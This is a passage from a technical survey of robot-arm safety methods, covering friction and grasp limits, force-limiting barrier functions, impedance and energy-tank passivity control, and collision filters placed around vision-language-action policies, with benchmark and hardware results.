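The surfaces can't overlap, the finger can't pull on the plate, and at least one of the two quantities is always zero. If the finger presses, friction can supply a sideways force β of at most

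‖β‖ ≤ μγ

where μ is the coefficient of friction. The contact sticks as long as the sideways force it needs is below this limit, and slides when it needs more. Drawn as arrows, all the forces a sticking contact can supply form a cone around the direction of pressing, called the friction cone. Its sides lean 27 degrees from the centre line if μ is 0.5, and only 11 degrees if μ is 0.2.

Suppose two fingers hold a 500-gram plate by its rim. Friction at the two contacts must support the plate's weight of 4.9 newtons, so if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger must squeeze with at least 4.9 newtons. If grease lowers the coefficient to 0.2, the minimum rises to 12.3 newtons, and to 14.8 if the arm also accelerates the plate upwards at 2 metres per second squared. A proof that the plate won't slip therefore needs a lower limit on friction and an upper limit on weight.

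When four fingertips handle an object, each can be off it, sticking to it or sliding on it. This gives 81 combinations, each with its own equations of motion. Liu (2025), in *Reachable Sets for Control and Planning*, reduces this problem for two arms that turn a large object between them. Liu's planner groups positions that the arms can move the object between, whatever contacts this takes, and covers all the object's positions with 36 such groups. The plans worked on real arms, but the planner only finds motions and doesn't prove them safe, and its simplified groups can extend slightly beyond what the arms can reach.

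### A millimetre too far

If an arm holds its position rigidly and its target lies 1 millimetre inside a surface, it presses on the surface with a force equal to the surface's stiffness times 1 millimetre. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes simulations of a large arm touching a wall and a ceiling with a stiffness of 1 million newtons per metre. At that stiffness, a 1-millimetre error produces 1,000 newtons, about the weight of a 100-kilogram person.

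The contact force also depends on speed. If a mass m hits a spring of stiffness k at speed v, the force peaks at v√(km). The last column below gives this peak force for a 4-kilogram mass at 0.1 metres per second, which is slow for an arm.

| Surface | Stiffness | Force from a 1 mm error | Peak force on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft spring | 200 N/m | 0.2 N | 3 N |
| Person's hand, held still | 75,000 N/m | 75 N | 55 N |
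| Plate on a table (assumed) | 100,000 N/m | 100 N | 63 N |
| Wall in the heavy-duty simulation | 1,000,000 N/m | 1,000 N | 200 N |

Such abrupt forces make error bounds that assume smooth dynamics useless. For example, a disturbance observer's error bound grows with how fast the remainder changes. If the 10-kilogram arm from the wall example touches the plate at 0.1 metres per second, the force rises by 10,000 newtons per second. With the earlier observer bandwidth of 80 per second, the error bound becomes 37.5 metres per second squared, nearly 19 times the deceleration the motors can produce. On a perfectly rigid surface, the force would jump instantly and no finite bound would exist.

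Zhang and colleagues note that a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when a contact begins or starts to slide, so an engineer may need a different function for each kind of contact.

### Making the arm behave like a spring

Impedance control reduces the force by letting the hand give way. The controller makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

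Mẍ + Dẋ + Kx = F

Here x is the hand's displacement from the target, F is the force the object exerts on the hand, and the engineer chooses the virtual mass M, damping D and stiffness K. If K is 600 newtons per metre, a target 1 millimetre inside the simulated wall produces a force of 0.6 newtons instead of 1,000.

This doesn't limit the force by itself. If a learned policy puts the target 10 centimetres inside the table, the same soft arm presses with 60 newtons. The control software also has little effect on the force of the first impact. For the impacts listed in the table above, the force peaks after about 10 milliseconds on the plate and 3 milliseconds on the wall, so the peak depends mostly on the real mass and speed of the hand.

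*Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Lawan, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds hard limits on joint positions and speeds. The controller was tested in simulation on a seven-joint Kinova arm while a simulated person pushed the hand for two seconds with up to about 32 newtons. The controller's model had every physical parameter wrong by up to 50 percent and left out friction. The controller still stayed within the joint and torque limits, while an ordinary impedance controller with the same faulty model broke both.

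Their theorem holds only for pushes that the motors can resist within their torque limits. When Lawan and colleagues cut the limit on four joints to 15 newton-metres in simulation, some pushes were too strong, and the controller kept the joints within their own limits by exceeding the torque limits. A real arm would lose its guarantee if those motors could deliver no more than 15 newton-metres. To warn of this, the software continually estimates the largest push for which all the limits can hold.

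If an arm learns while a safety filter is active, it can adapt to counteract the filter. This happened in a comparison controller, whose learning component treated the filter's corrections as model errors. When the filter stopped intervening, the torques oscillated violently. Lawan and colleagues avoid this by training on the difference between the arm's motion and the filtered command, rather than the original command.

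The theorem covers the arm's joints, but not how hard the hand presses on an object such as an egg. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) addresses force more directly. A vision-language model chooses the stiffness and damping from images and the instruction, and measured forces are then used to correct them. This reduced force violations in simulation and on a real robot, but the paper does not prove that none will occur.

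### Barrier functions on contact force

A barrier function can limit the force itself, with h = F_max − F. If the surface acts as a spring of stiffness k, the force rises at k times the speed v at which the hand moves into it. The barrier condition then becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ γ(F_max − F)/k

*Guarding Force* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea with an assumed stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a barrier gain γ of 10 per second. With a force limit of 5 newtons, the hand may move inwards at up to 0.25 metres per second when it first touches the surface, and at up to 0.05 metres per second when the force reaches 4 newtons. At 5 newtons, it may not move any further inwards.

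The real stiffness will differ from 200, so a force sensor measures the mismatch, software estimates how fast the mismatch is changing, and the filter subtracts a margin for the error in this estimate. The proof assumes a known limit on the mismatch's second derivative, which is how fast its rate of change varies. It covers only the time during contact, not the moment contact begins.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on a real UR3e arm, which pressed repeatedly on a spring, a dense sponge, and the two combined. The surface was 11 millimetres from where the controller assumed it was. The force limits were 5 newtons for the spring, 5 for the sponge, and 3 for the combination. The arm exceeded these limits with a conventional compliant controller but stayed within them with the filter. All three surfaces were soft, and the arm exchanged data with the controller only 50 times per second.

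The same settings would fail on the plate, which has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. The filter would let the hand arrive at 0.25 metres per second, and by the next update the hand could have moved 5 millimetres, enough to produce a force of 500 newtons if neither the arm nor the plate gave way. With the correct stiffness, the filter would limit the speed at first touch to half a millimetre per second. If the cameras located the plate only to within a centimetre, the hand would then need 20 seconds to find it. A compliant fingertip is a better solution because it lowers the stiffness the formula must allow for.

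*Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also attributes violations mainly to the time between updates, during which the robot could leave the safe set before the next calculation. Its force-limiting barrier worked in simulation and on a real air-driven soft robot, but with very aggressive settings the robot exceeded the force limit in both.

### Smoothing the contact

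A planner that has to decide where and when to touch something can't easily work with a force that switches on abruptly. Many planners therefore replace the condition φγ = 0 with φγ = κ, where κ is a small positive number. The force then rises steeply but smoothly as the gap closes, but it also acts before the objects touch. With κ = 0.0001 newton-metres, a box held up by a contact force of 0.25 newtons hovers 0.4 millimetres above the floor.

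Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, add a force-limiting barrier to a smoothed contact model. Their filter predicts the force at the next time step with a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the force curves more sharply.

A smaller κ is not always safer, even though it makes the model more realistic and made the prediction more accurate in the box example. In one test with a force limit of 0.25 newtons, only a κ of 0.0001 kept the force within the limit, while the other three values, some larger and some smaller, failed. The force equals κ divided by the gap, so reducing κ lowers the force only if the gap doesn't shrink by as large a factor. The gap depends on the filter's commands, which also change with κ.

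Lee and colleagues therefore test several values of κ in advance and then tighten the barrier by a margin for the prediction error. They compared the ordinary and tightened barriers with no filter in simulations of four systems: a box on the floor, a pushed object, a box tipped over its edge, and a hopping robot. Without a filter, the peak force exceeded the limit by 8 to 33 percent. The ordinary barrier reduced the excess to less than 1 percent, and the tightened barrier eliminated it. The tightening didn't make the filter too conservative either. The box-tipping task failed with the ordinary barrier but succeeded with the tightened one.

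The proof covers the smoothed model and requires the margin to be at least as large as every prediction error. Lee and colleagues set it from errors they observed in simulated runs, so it has the same weakness as other measured bounds. To extend the proof to unsmoothed contact, they add a second margin, which they derive but don't test:

(m/T)(v_max − v_min)

Here m is the effective mass at the contact, T is the length of a time step, and v_max and v_min are the limits on the speed after contact. For a 4-kilogram mass, steps of 10 milliseconds and a speed range of 0.1 metres per second, this margin is 40 newtons. With steps of 1 millisecond it is 400 newtons, more than most kitchen objects can reliably withstand. A bound this loose would rule out almost any useful contact, so a tighter one is needed.

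### Passivity and the energy inequality

Passivity avoids the need for a model of the object by limiting energy instead of force. Consider the spring-like hand moving along a line at speed v, so that Mv̇ + Dv + Kx = F. Multiplying both sides by v gives

d/dt(½Mv² + ½Kx²) = Fv − Dv²

The expression in brackets is the energy V stored in the virtual mass and spring. Fv is the power that the object feeds into the hand, and Dv² is the power lost in the damper, which is never negative. Leaving out the loss and adding up over time gives

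V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫Fv dt

V(t) can't be negative, so the total energy that the hand delivers to the object is at most V(0), the energy stored at the start. A system with this property is called passive. The derivation holds whether the hand touches an egg, a sponge or a table. If the object can't generate energy either, the energy of the two together can't grow, so the hand can't bounce harder and harder on a plate.

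The inequality no longer holds if the controller changes the stiffness K during the task. If the virtual spring is compressed by 5 centimetres and K rises from 200 to 2,000 newtons per metre, the stored energy rises from 0.25 to 2.5 joules, and the motors supply the difference.

An energy tank is a software variable that tracks the energy available for such changes. The controller adds the energy lost in the damper to the tank and subtracts the energy needed for every increase in stiffness or virtual mass. If the tank holds too little, the controller makes only part of the change. The sum of the tank energy and the stored energy then satisfies the inequality.

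*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) places an energy tank between a VLA and an arm. The VLA identifies the object and proposes mass, damping and stiffness values, and a shield checks these proposals 250 times per second. If a change requires 2.25 joules and the tank has 1 joule available, the shield applies 37 percent of the change, using the paper's safety factor of 1.2. The proof holds for any proposal, including a random or outdated one.

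### What an energy limit leaves open

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passivity limits energy but not peak force. If an energy E goes into compressing a surface of stiffness k, the force reaches √(2kE). Their energy tank starts with 10 units, presumably joules. If all of that went into the plate, the force would peak at about 1,400 newtons. Keeping the force below 20 newtons would require keeping the energy below 0.002 joules, which is roughly the kinetic energy of a 4-kilogram mass moving at 3 centimetres per second.

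In 192 simulated runs of a plug-insertion task, the shield never broke the passivity condition, but 9 runs still failed the safety criterion, which also includes force and torque limits. In another test, 30 of 144 runs failed that criterion when the shield received random proposals, while none failed with proper proposals from the VLA. The contact force clearly depends on the VLA, although the energy guarantee may not.

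For this reason, Cao and colleagues add a force monitor that slows the arm at a sideways force of 15 newtons and stops it at 25. They attempted 30 insertions with each of three controllers on a real AUBO arm, and none of the 90 runs triggered a force threshold. The full system inserted the plug in 27 of its 30 attempts, an energy tank without the VLA in 18, and a shield without the VLA's understanding of the scene in 11. In a harder test with a car-charging plug, the full system succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 of 30 for a VLA that controlled the arm directly.

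The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much energy the tank holds at the start. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) points out that a tank with very large initial energy still satisfies the theorem while allowing "practically unstable behaviors". The tank has no effect on the controller until that energy runs out. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) argues that, because a tank can make any control action formally passive, engineers should use it to monitor energy and power, not just to obtain a proof.

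Like the barrier theorem, the derivation assumes continuous control. A real controller holds each force until its next update, so the virtual spring pushes slightly too weakly while the hand moves in and slightly too hard while it moves out. If the hand presses in 5 centimetres and returns at 0.1 metres per second, with a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre and updates every 4 milliseconds, this adds about 0.04 joules of energy. A little damping absorbs that energy, but the proof has to account for it. Cao and colleagues' theorem includes a numerical error term at every step. If that term were only 0.001 joules, the arm could gain 0.25 joules per second at that update rate.

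Finally, a passive arm can drop things. If the gripper gently opens 90 centimetres above the floor, the 500-gram plate lands with 4.4 joules of kinetic energy, all from gravity. Slowly tipping a coffee pot over someone's lap also takes hardly any energy.

Two studies apply energy limits to reinforcement learning. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) found that ordinary training didn't guarantee passivity. With an energy tank during both training and use, the policy completed its task without exceeding the force limit, in simulation and on a real seven-joint Franka arm. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) also limits power, the rate at which the arm can use its energy. Its tests, also in simulation and on a Franka arm, involved pushing a box and sliding through a maze. Because power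 is force times speed (P = Fv), limiting it restricts the force a moving hand can apply, but when the hand is almost still, even a small power allows a large force.

### Holding a plate and carrying a tray

A grasp has force closure if the fingers, by squeezing hard enough, can resist a push or twist in any direction while keeping their contact forces inside the friction cones. In *Safe and Steerable Geometric Motion Policies for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, Wu, Bonalli and colleagues turn this condition into a barrier function, so that the fingers settle into such a grasp and keep it while they move.

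In 120 trials on a real arm with a four-fingered hand, the method grasped household objects 111 times. The 20 objects weighed 64 to 613 grams. The hand also turned a bottle through more than 360 degrees with the palm facing down, even with loose weights inside the bottle and the arm swinging.

The guarantee covers only the positions of the fingers. Wu and colleagues say their method is kinematic and leaves contact forces to a lower-level controller. The failures were concentrated among heavy objects, which need more force than the hand can easily supply, and flat ones, for which small errors in the estimated position matter more. The researchers had also scanned each object beforehand, whereas a kitchen arm would have to estimate the shape of a new jug from its cameras.

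An object standing on a tray is held down by its own weight, so there is no grip force to choose. It starts to slide if the tray's horizontal acceleration exceeds μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the object and the tray and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It tips over if the acceleration exceeds gr/c, where r is the radius of its base and c is the height of its centre of mass. For a glass with a base radius of 3 centimetres, the tipping limit is 4.9 metres per second squared if the centre of mass is 6 centimetres up, and 3.3 if it is 9 centimetres up. Weight cancels out of both formulas, so the limits can be calculated without it.

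Heins and Schoellig (2024), in *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters*, require such conditions to hold despite large uncertainty about the object's mass distribution. They can also check a motion against every mass distribution that could physically fit inside a given shape. In hardware tests, their robot consistently carried a 56-centimetre-tall object that it dropped when using simpler methods. *Serving Time* (2023) presents a planner with a safety proof that also allows for uncertainty about the arm's own mass. The planner requires the object to stay put on the tray, so it still needs a reliable lower limit on friction.

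### From kitchen harms to formulas

Some harms in the kitchen translate easily into conditions that these methods can work with, and others barely do.

| Harm | Condition | What the engineer must bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing too hard on a plate | Contact force below a limit | Stiffness, plate position and impact speed |
| Cracking an egg | Grip force below a limit | The strength of the weakest egg |
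| Dropping a plate | Friction forces inside the cone | Lowest friction and highest weight |
| Toppling a glass on a tray | Acceleration below μg and gr/c | Lowest friction and highest centre of mass |
| Spilling soup | Liquid stays below the rim | Fill level, thickness and sloshing |
| Tearing a cloth | No short formula | Weave, wear, folds and snags |

The first four are usable. But if the weakest egg cracks under less force than it takes to hold the slipperiest one, the arm needs a softer gripper or a spoon.

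It is harder to guarantee that the arm won't spill soup. A bowl with a radius of 8 centimetres, filled to 2 centimetres below the rim, spills at 14 degrees when the arm tilts it slowly, so the 15-degree tilt limit in SafeVLA-Bench wouldn't prevent a spill. A steady sideways acceleration of 2.45 metres per second squared has the same effect on a level bowl. Sloshing can make the soup spill much sooner, especially if the arm moves in rhythm with it, and how much sooner depends on whether the bowl contains broth or stew. An engineer can require very small tilts and accelerations and prove that the arm stays within those limits, but only experiments can show that the soup then stays in the bowl.

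Even a substitute is hard to find for the cloth. Zhang and colleagues give "do not exceed 5 N on cable" as an example of an instruction that software could translate into a force limit. The same limit on a tablecloth might prevent most tears, but a frayed edge could still rip. A tug of less than 5 N could also pull a glass off the table without damaging the cloth.

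## Collision filters on learned general-purpose policies

Limits on force and energy matter for things the arm touches on purpose, but everything else within reach is an obstacle. When the arm fetches a plate from a breakfast table, for example, the obstacles include the coffee pot, the glasses and the person sitting there, and a VLA comes with no guarantee that it will avoid them. A collision filter is a safety filter between the VLA and the motors that checks each proposed motion against a map of the obstacles.

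In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind that covers the whole arm and whatever it holds. They tested it with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. On their real robot, the VLA processes camera images ten times per second and proposes the next 16 steps for the hand. The filter runs 150 times per second. It joins the proposed steps into a path and steers the hand along it as far as safety allows. A filter that acted only once per batch of steps would react too slowly to a person reaching across the table.

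### A map of what the arm must not touch

VLPSA divides a 1.5-metre cube of space into 1-centimetre cells, and two laser scanners and two stereo cameras measure where the surfaces are. The software raises its estimate of the probability that a cell is occupied when a sensor detects a surface in it, and lowers the estimate when a sensor detects a surface behind it through the cell. The software updates this map more than 60 times per second.

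The sensors also detect the arm itself, and if it stayed in the map, the filter would treat the arm's own elbow as an obstacle. The software therefore calculates the arm's position from the joint sensors and ignores anything detected within a small distance of the arm. As a result, the map also omits any obstacle that is this close to the arm at the start.

The arm also has to touch the object it is fetching and the place where the object belongs. An image-recognition program draws a box around each of them, and the software clears the cells inside. The filter then no longer protects the plate, or presumably anything else in the boxes, from a hard knock.

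### A barrier function from Poisson's equation

A barrier function has to change smoothly from point to point, and a map of free and occupied cells doesn't. The distance to the nearest obstacle is an obvious candidate, but it has a kink wherever two obstacles are equally near, so its gradient is undefined there. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which tested its method on four-legged and humanoid robots, solves Poisson's equation instead:

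∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f in free space, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The engineer chooses f, which must be negative everywhere. In two dimensions, the solution h is like the height of a rubber sheet clamped along the edge of every obstacle and pushed up from below. It is zero at the obstacles, positive everywhere between them, and smooth.

Suppose the hand moves along a line between a glass and a coffee pot that are 40 centimetres apart. For f = −2, the solution is h = x(0.4 − x), where x is the distance to the glass in metres. With a barrier gain γ of 2 per second, the hand may approach the glass at the following speeds.

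| Distance to the glass | h | Slope of h | Highest speed towards the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.040 | 0 | No limit |
| 10 cm | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.30 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.0175 | 0.30 | 0.12 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.0039 | 0.38 | 0.02 m/s |

The slope at the glass itself is 0.4. It isn't zero, which is one of the conditions of the barrier theorem.

In three dimensions, a computer can solve the equation by setting each free cell to the average of its six neighbours plus a small amount that depends on f, and repeating this across the grid until the values settle. One solution covers every obstacle in the map, whatever its shape, so no obstacle needs its own formula.

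Small cells make the update slow. For a cube 2.4 metres wide, a full update with 1-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 26 centimetres. VLPSA therefore solves the equation twice, with 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cells for the small region where the task takes place. Together, the two solutions take 8.5 milliseconds. At each point, the filter uses the larger of the two values of h. This works because both grids overestimate the occupied space, so a point is free if either solution is positive there.

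### One command for the whole arm

The filter checks sample points spread over the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles to cover the gaps between them, as in Wilkinson and colleagues' earlier full-body filter. Each sample point yᵢ adds an inequality:

∇h(yᵢ)·Jᵢ(q)v + ∂h/∂t ≥ −αh(yᵢ)

Here v is the list of joint speeds that the filter chooses, and the matrix Jᵢ(q) converts them into the speed of the sample point. The term ∂h/∂t is the rate at which h changes because the obstacles move. In one timing test, VLPSA used 679 sample points with two inequalities each and solved the quadratic program in about 1.4 milliseconds. The filter must satisfy all of these inequalities, but following the VLA's path is only a soft goal, which the filter gives up when the path conflicts with safety.

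When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds sample points on the surface of a volume that encloses the object. The proof then covers the object too, as long as it stays fixed in the gripper, remains inside this volume and starts clear of all obstacles. A plate lying on a table touches the table, so it doesn't start clear, and h is negative at some of its sample points. The barrier condition requires h to rise at those points, which moves the plate towards the safe set, but the guarantee begins only once the plate is inside that set.

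The proof uses the kinematic model, so it also needs a low-level controller that accurately follows the commanded joint speeds. It assumes that the joints can move any sample point away from an obstacle it has reached. This isn't true of points on the base, which can't move. Wilkinson and colleagues had already pointed out that no command can protect the base. The inequalities for different points can also conflict.

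### Results on SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, the usual benchmark for such filters, and AEGIS, the first filter tested on it. SafeLIBERO takes 16 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, and makes two scenes from each, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle directly in the arm's way. Each of the 32 scenes has 50 episodes with different object positions.

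Wilkinson and colleagues ran π0.5 on all 1,600 episodes without a filter, with AEGIS, and with VLPSA.

| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76.9 to 8.8 percent, and the robot completed slightly more tasks than without a filter. Much of the improvement over AEGIS came from protecting the held object.

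However, VLPSA did not safely complete more tasks than AEGIS, since the difference between 52.1 and 54.4 percent is within the margin of error. It mostly replaced collisions with unfinished tasks, leaving 39 percent of episodes safe but unfinished, compared with 19 percent for AEGIS. That trade is worthwhile when a collision could do serious harm, as with a pot of hot coffee, but not when the obstacle is an empty cereal box.

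The results also varied by type of task. On the longest tasks, VLPSA raised completion from 39.5 to 53 percent. On tasks that vary the object to pick up, completion fell from 49.5 to 39 percent, although the share completed without a collision nearly doubled. After the filter pushed the arm off its path, the VLA sometimes tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real Franka FR3 arm. They trained π0.5 on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered policy completed the task but hit several objects, and the filtered policy completed it without hitting any. In another trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the arm's way. The arm avoided them and delivered the banana twice.

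These demonstrations don't give a failure rate, but they do show that the method works with real sensors. In the earlier hardware tests, the moving obstacle was a second robot arm, and the filter calculated that arm's position from its joint sensors. VLPSA had to find the person and the ball by itself. It still can't handle arbitrarily fast obstacles. The real system solved Poisson's equation 40 times per second, and a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 centimetres between two solutions. Avoiding a fast enough obstacle would also require the arm to exceed its speed limits.

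### Why a filter with a proof still collides

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute VLPSA's remaining collisions to three ways in which the assumptions of its proof fail. One is that the cameras never saw the obstacle, so it wasn't in the map. Another is that the held object slipped a long way in the gripper, so the sample points no longer matched its position.

The other cause is that the simulator calculates contacts with simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible objects. The filter uses the visible surfaces, so the arm can hit an invisible corner. The contact pushes the arm off its commanded motion, which breaks the assumption about the low-level controller, and the arm may then hit the visible object too. Real objects don't have this mismatch, but a person leaning on the arm's elbow would break the same assumption.

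Because of this quirk, Wilkinson and colleagues counted a collision only if the visible surfaces met or the obstacle moved without any recorded contact. This excluded 11 percent of the base policy's collisions but 59 percent of VLPSA's, so the correction makes VLPSA look considerably better. They report that their main comparisons also hold under the benchmark's original rule, which counts any episode in which the obstacle moves more than 1 millimetre.

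AEGIS also has a theorem. The system uses a vision-language model to identify the most dangerous obstacle, encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids, and keeps the ellipsoids apart. The theorem guarantees that the hand won't hit the obstacle if the model identifies the right one and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the hand. But to remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20 percent of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre. On a coffee pot, those points might well include the spout, so the ellipsoid may not fully enclose the obstacle.

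In Hu and colleagues' own tests, AEGIS raised the collision avoidance rate from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception rather than the control method, but acknowledge that parts of the arm other than the hand can also collide.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) provides evidence that imperfect perception accounts for only some of the collisions that remain with a filter. The paper extends AEGIS to cover the wrist and forearm and to track moving obstacles. In a test where the obstacle slid 30 centimetres during the episode, collisions occurred in 46 percent of episodes without the filter and 22.4 percent with it. The rate was still 18.4 percent when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion from the simulator.

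Perfect perception therefore prevented less than a fifth of the remaining collisions. Some of the others probably involve the elbow, the upper arm or the held object, which the filter doesn't cover. The filter also assumes a particular relation between how the hand and forearm move, which the simulated arm's controller doesn't have to follow. If the quadratic program has no solution, the software carries out the VLA's original command, which may be dangerous. For reasons like these, Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

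A real SO-101 arm had to place objects while someone moved an obstacle by hand. With the filter, it touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts and completed 11 placements. Without the filter, it touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 attempts and completed 13 placements.

### Which assumption each filter relaxes

AEGIS does not need an engineer to describe the obstacles in advance, but it locates its one obstacle only at the start of the task and assumes the obstacle then stays still. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. Its filter, KNOWS, tracks every object in the scene and treats each one as an obstacle unless the VLA is reaching for it.

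KNOWS identifies that object from the VLA's own attention heads, components that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the output. In π0.5, one of these heads reliably concentrates on the object the policy is about to approach, and reading that head takes less than a millisecond. If two objects receive similar attention, the filter treats both as obstacles.

Park and colleagues added a level with moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. On that level, averaged over the four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in 76 percent of episodes without a filter, 71 percent with a filter that knew only the obstacle's initial position, and 27 percent with KNOWS. With static obstacles, collisions occurred in 27 percent of episodes with KNOWS and 21 percent with the simpler filter, but the simpler filter had an unfair advantage because it got the obstacle's position from the simulator.

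The drawback is that KNOWS stops protecting whatever the VLA attends to. If the VLA mistakes the coffee pot for the milk jug and reaches for the pot, the filter doesn't stop the arm. The researchers describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) develops path-consistent braking for diffusion policies, neural networks that generate a series of motions by gradually turning random noise into a plan. The filter, PACS, changes the arm's speed along its path but never the path itself. Like the SARA shield, it uses fail-safe trajectories and reachable sets, but it plans a smooth motion through a whole series of proposed steps rather than stopping at each one.

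| Filter | What it keeps apart | Assumption it relaxes | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The hand and one obstacle | An engineer has described the obstacle | The obstacle stays where it was |
| KNOWS | The hand and everything but the target | Obstacles stay where they were | The VLA's attention shows the right target |
| Agarwal's filter | Gripper, wrist and forearm, and one obstacle | Only the hand can hit something | The obstacle slides without turning or rising |
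| VLPSA | The whole arm, the held object and everything in the map | The arm's shape never changes | The sensors see every obstacle |
| PACS | The whole arm and moving people or objects | The policy can cope with a detour | The obstacle moves out of the way |

None of these filters corrects the decision to open the gripper, only the motion of the arm, so a VLA can drop a plate while the arm is at a safe distance from obstacles and still satisfy all of their barrier conditions.

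### Corrected motions the policy has never seen

A VLA learns from demonstrations in which nobody corrected the arm. Suppose the arm reaches for a plate and the filter pushes the hand up to avoid a coffee pot. The hand is now higher than in any demonstration, and the cameras show the table from an unfamiliar angle. The VLA may propose a useless motion, or one straight back towards the pot, so that the filter pushes the hand up again. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS could lift the hand to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never got back to its goal.

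On SafeLIBERO, Agarwal found that the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5 percent of episodes without a collision filter and 21.9 percent with one.

PACS avoids the problem by keeping the arm on the policy's path. Römer and colleagues also leave the arm's speed out of the policy's inputs, so slowing or stopping the arm doesn't produce inputs unlike the training data. They tested PACS on three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. The unfiltered policy completed 91 percent of the tasks on average, PACS up to 72 percent, and a barrier filter only 4 percent. Braking caused almost none of the loss with PACS. The policy completed 70 percent when the filter planned the same kind of smooth motion but never braked, so most of the loss came from converting hand positions into joint angles.

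When a real arm sorted blocks next to a person, the policy succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with PACS and 43 percent with a barrier filter. Across all the real-world tasks, the policies succeeded in about 80 percent of attempts with or without PACS, but PACS reduced the share of time the arm spent in an unsafe state from 56 percent to zero.

The comparison favours braking because a person's hand or a rolling ball eventually moves away. On most SafeLIBERO tasks, the obstacle is something like a coffee pot that stays where it is, so an arm that can only brake would presumably stop in front of it and not move again. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

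A filter could instead plan a way round the obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds waypoints that lead the hand past the obstacle and back to the VLA's original path. The barrier condition stays strict, and the waypoints only influence which safe command the filter picks. The method completed 49.7 percent of tasks without a collision, compared with 47.2 percent for AEGIS. With 10 episodes per task, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

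Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, change the training data instead. Their method, InteR-VLA, uses demonstrations that reach the same goal in different ways, so that the data covers more of the places where a filter might push the arm. They tested it on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. They trained every policy on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 additional ones, and used a filter that followed the design of AEGIS. The table shows how often the arm completed the task without a collision, out of 20 attempts each. GR00T N1.5 is a VLA from Nvidia.

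| Additional demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

After ordinary training, π0.5 was safe but almost useless with the filter on. Training it on varied demonstrations restored most of its usefulness, even when the demonstrations had no obstacles in the way. It also helped with obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types and positions.

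Huang and colleagues support this with a short proof that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states the robot visits under the filter, provided that the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones are. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption and doesn't imply that the policy will complete its task, so the experiments are much better evidence.

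One experiment suggests that a kitchen arm might not need 150 extra demonstrations for every chore. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 detours from the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task. The model then closed the drawer safely in 65 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent after ordinary training alone.

In the main experiment, the filtered arms made 240 attempts without a collision. It isn't clear why a filter based on AEGIS did so much better here than on SafeLIBERO, although the scenes were simpler and the researchers chose the obstacles themselves.

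Varied demonstrations can't replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, policies trained on varied paths avoided collisions in only 80 percent of attempts, and those trained on detours did so in 65 percent. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50 and 35 percent. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that generates collision-free demonstrations in simulation, similarly found that more diverse training data made policies safer, but they still took poor paths and misinterpreted some instructions.

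## Learned predictions of what is unsafe

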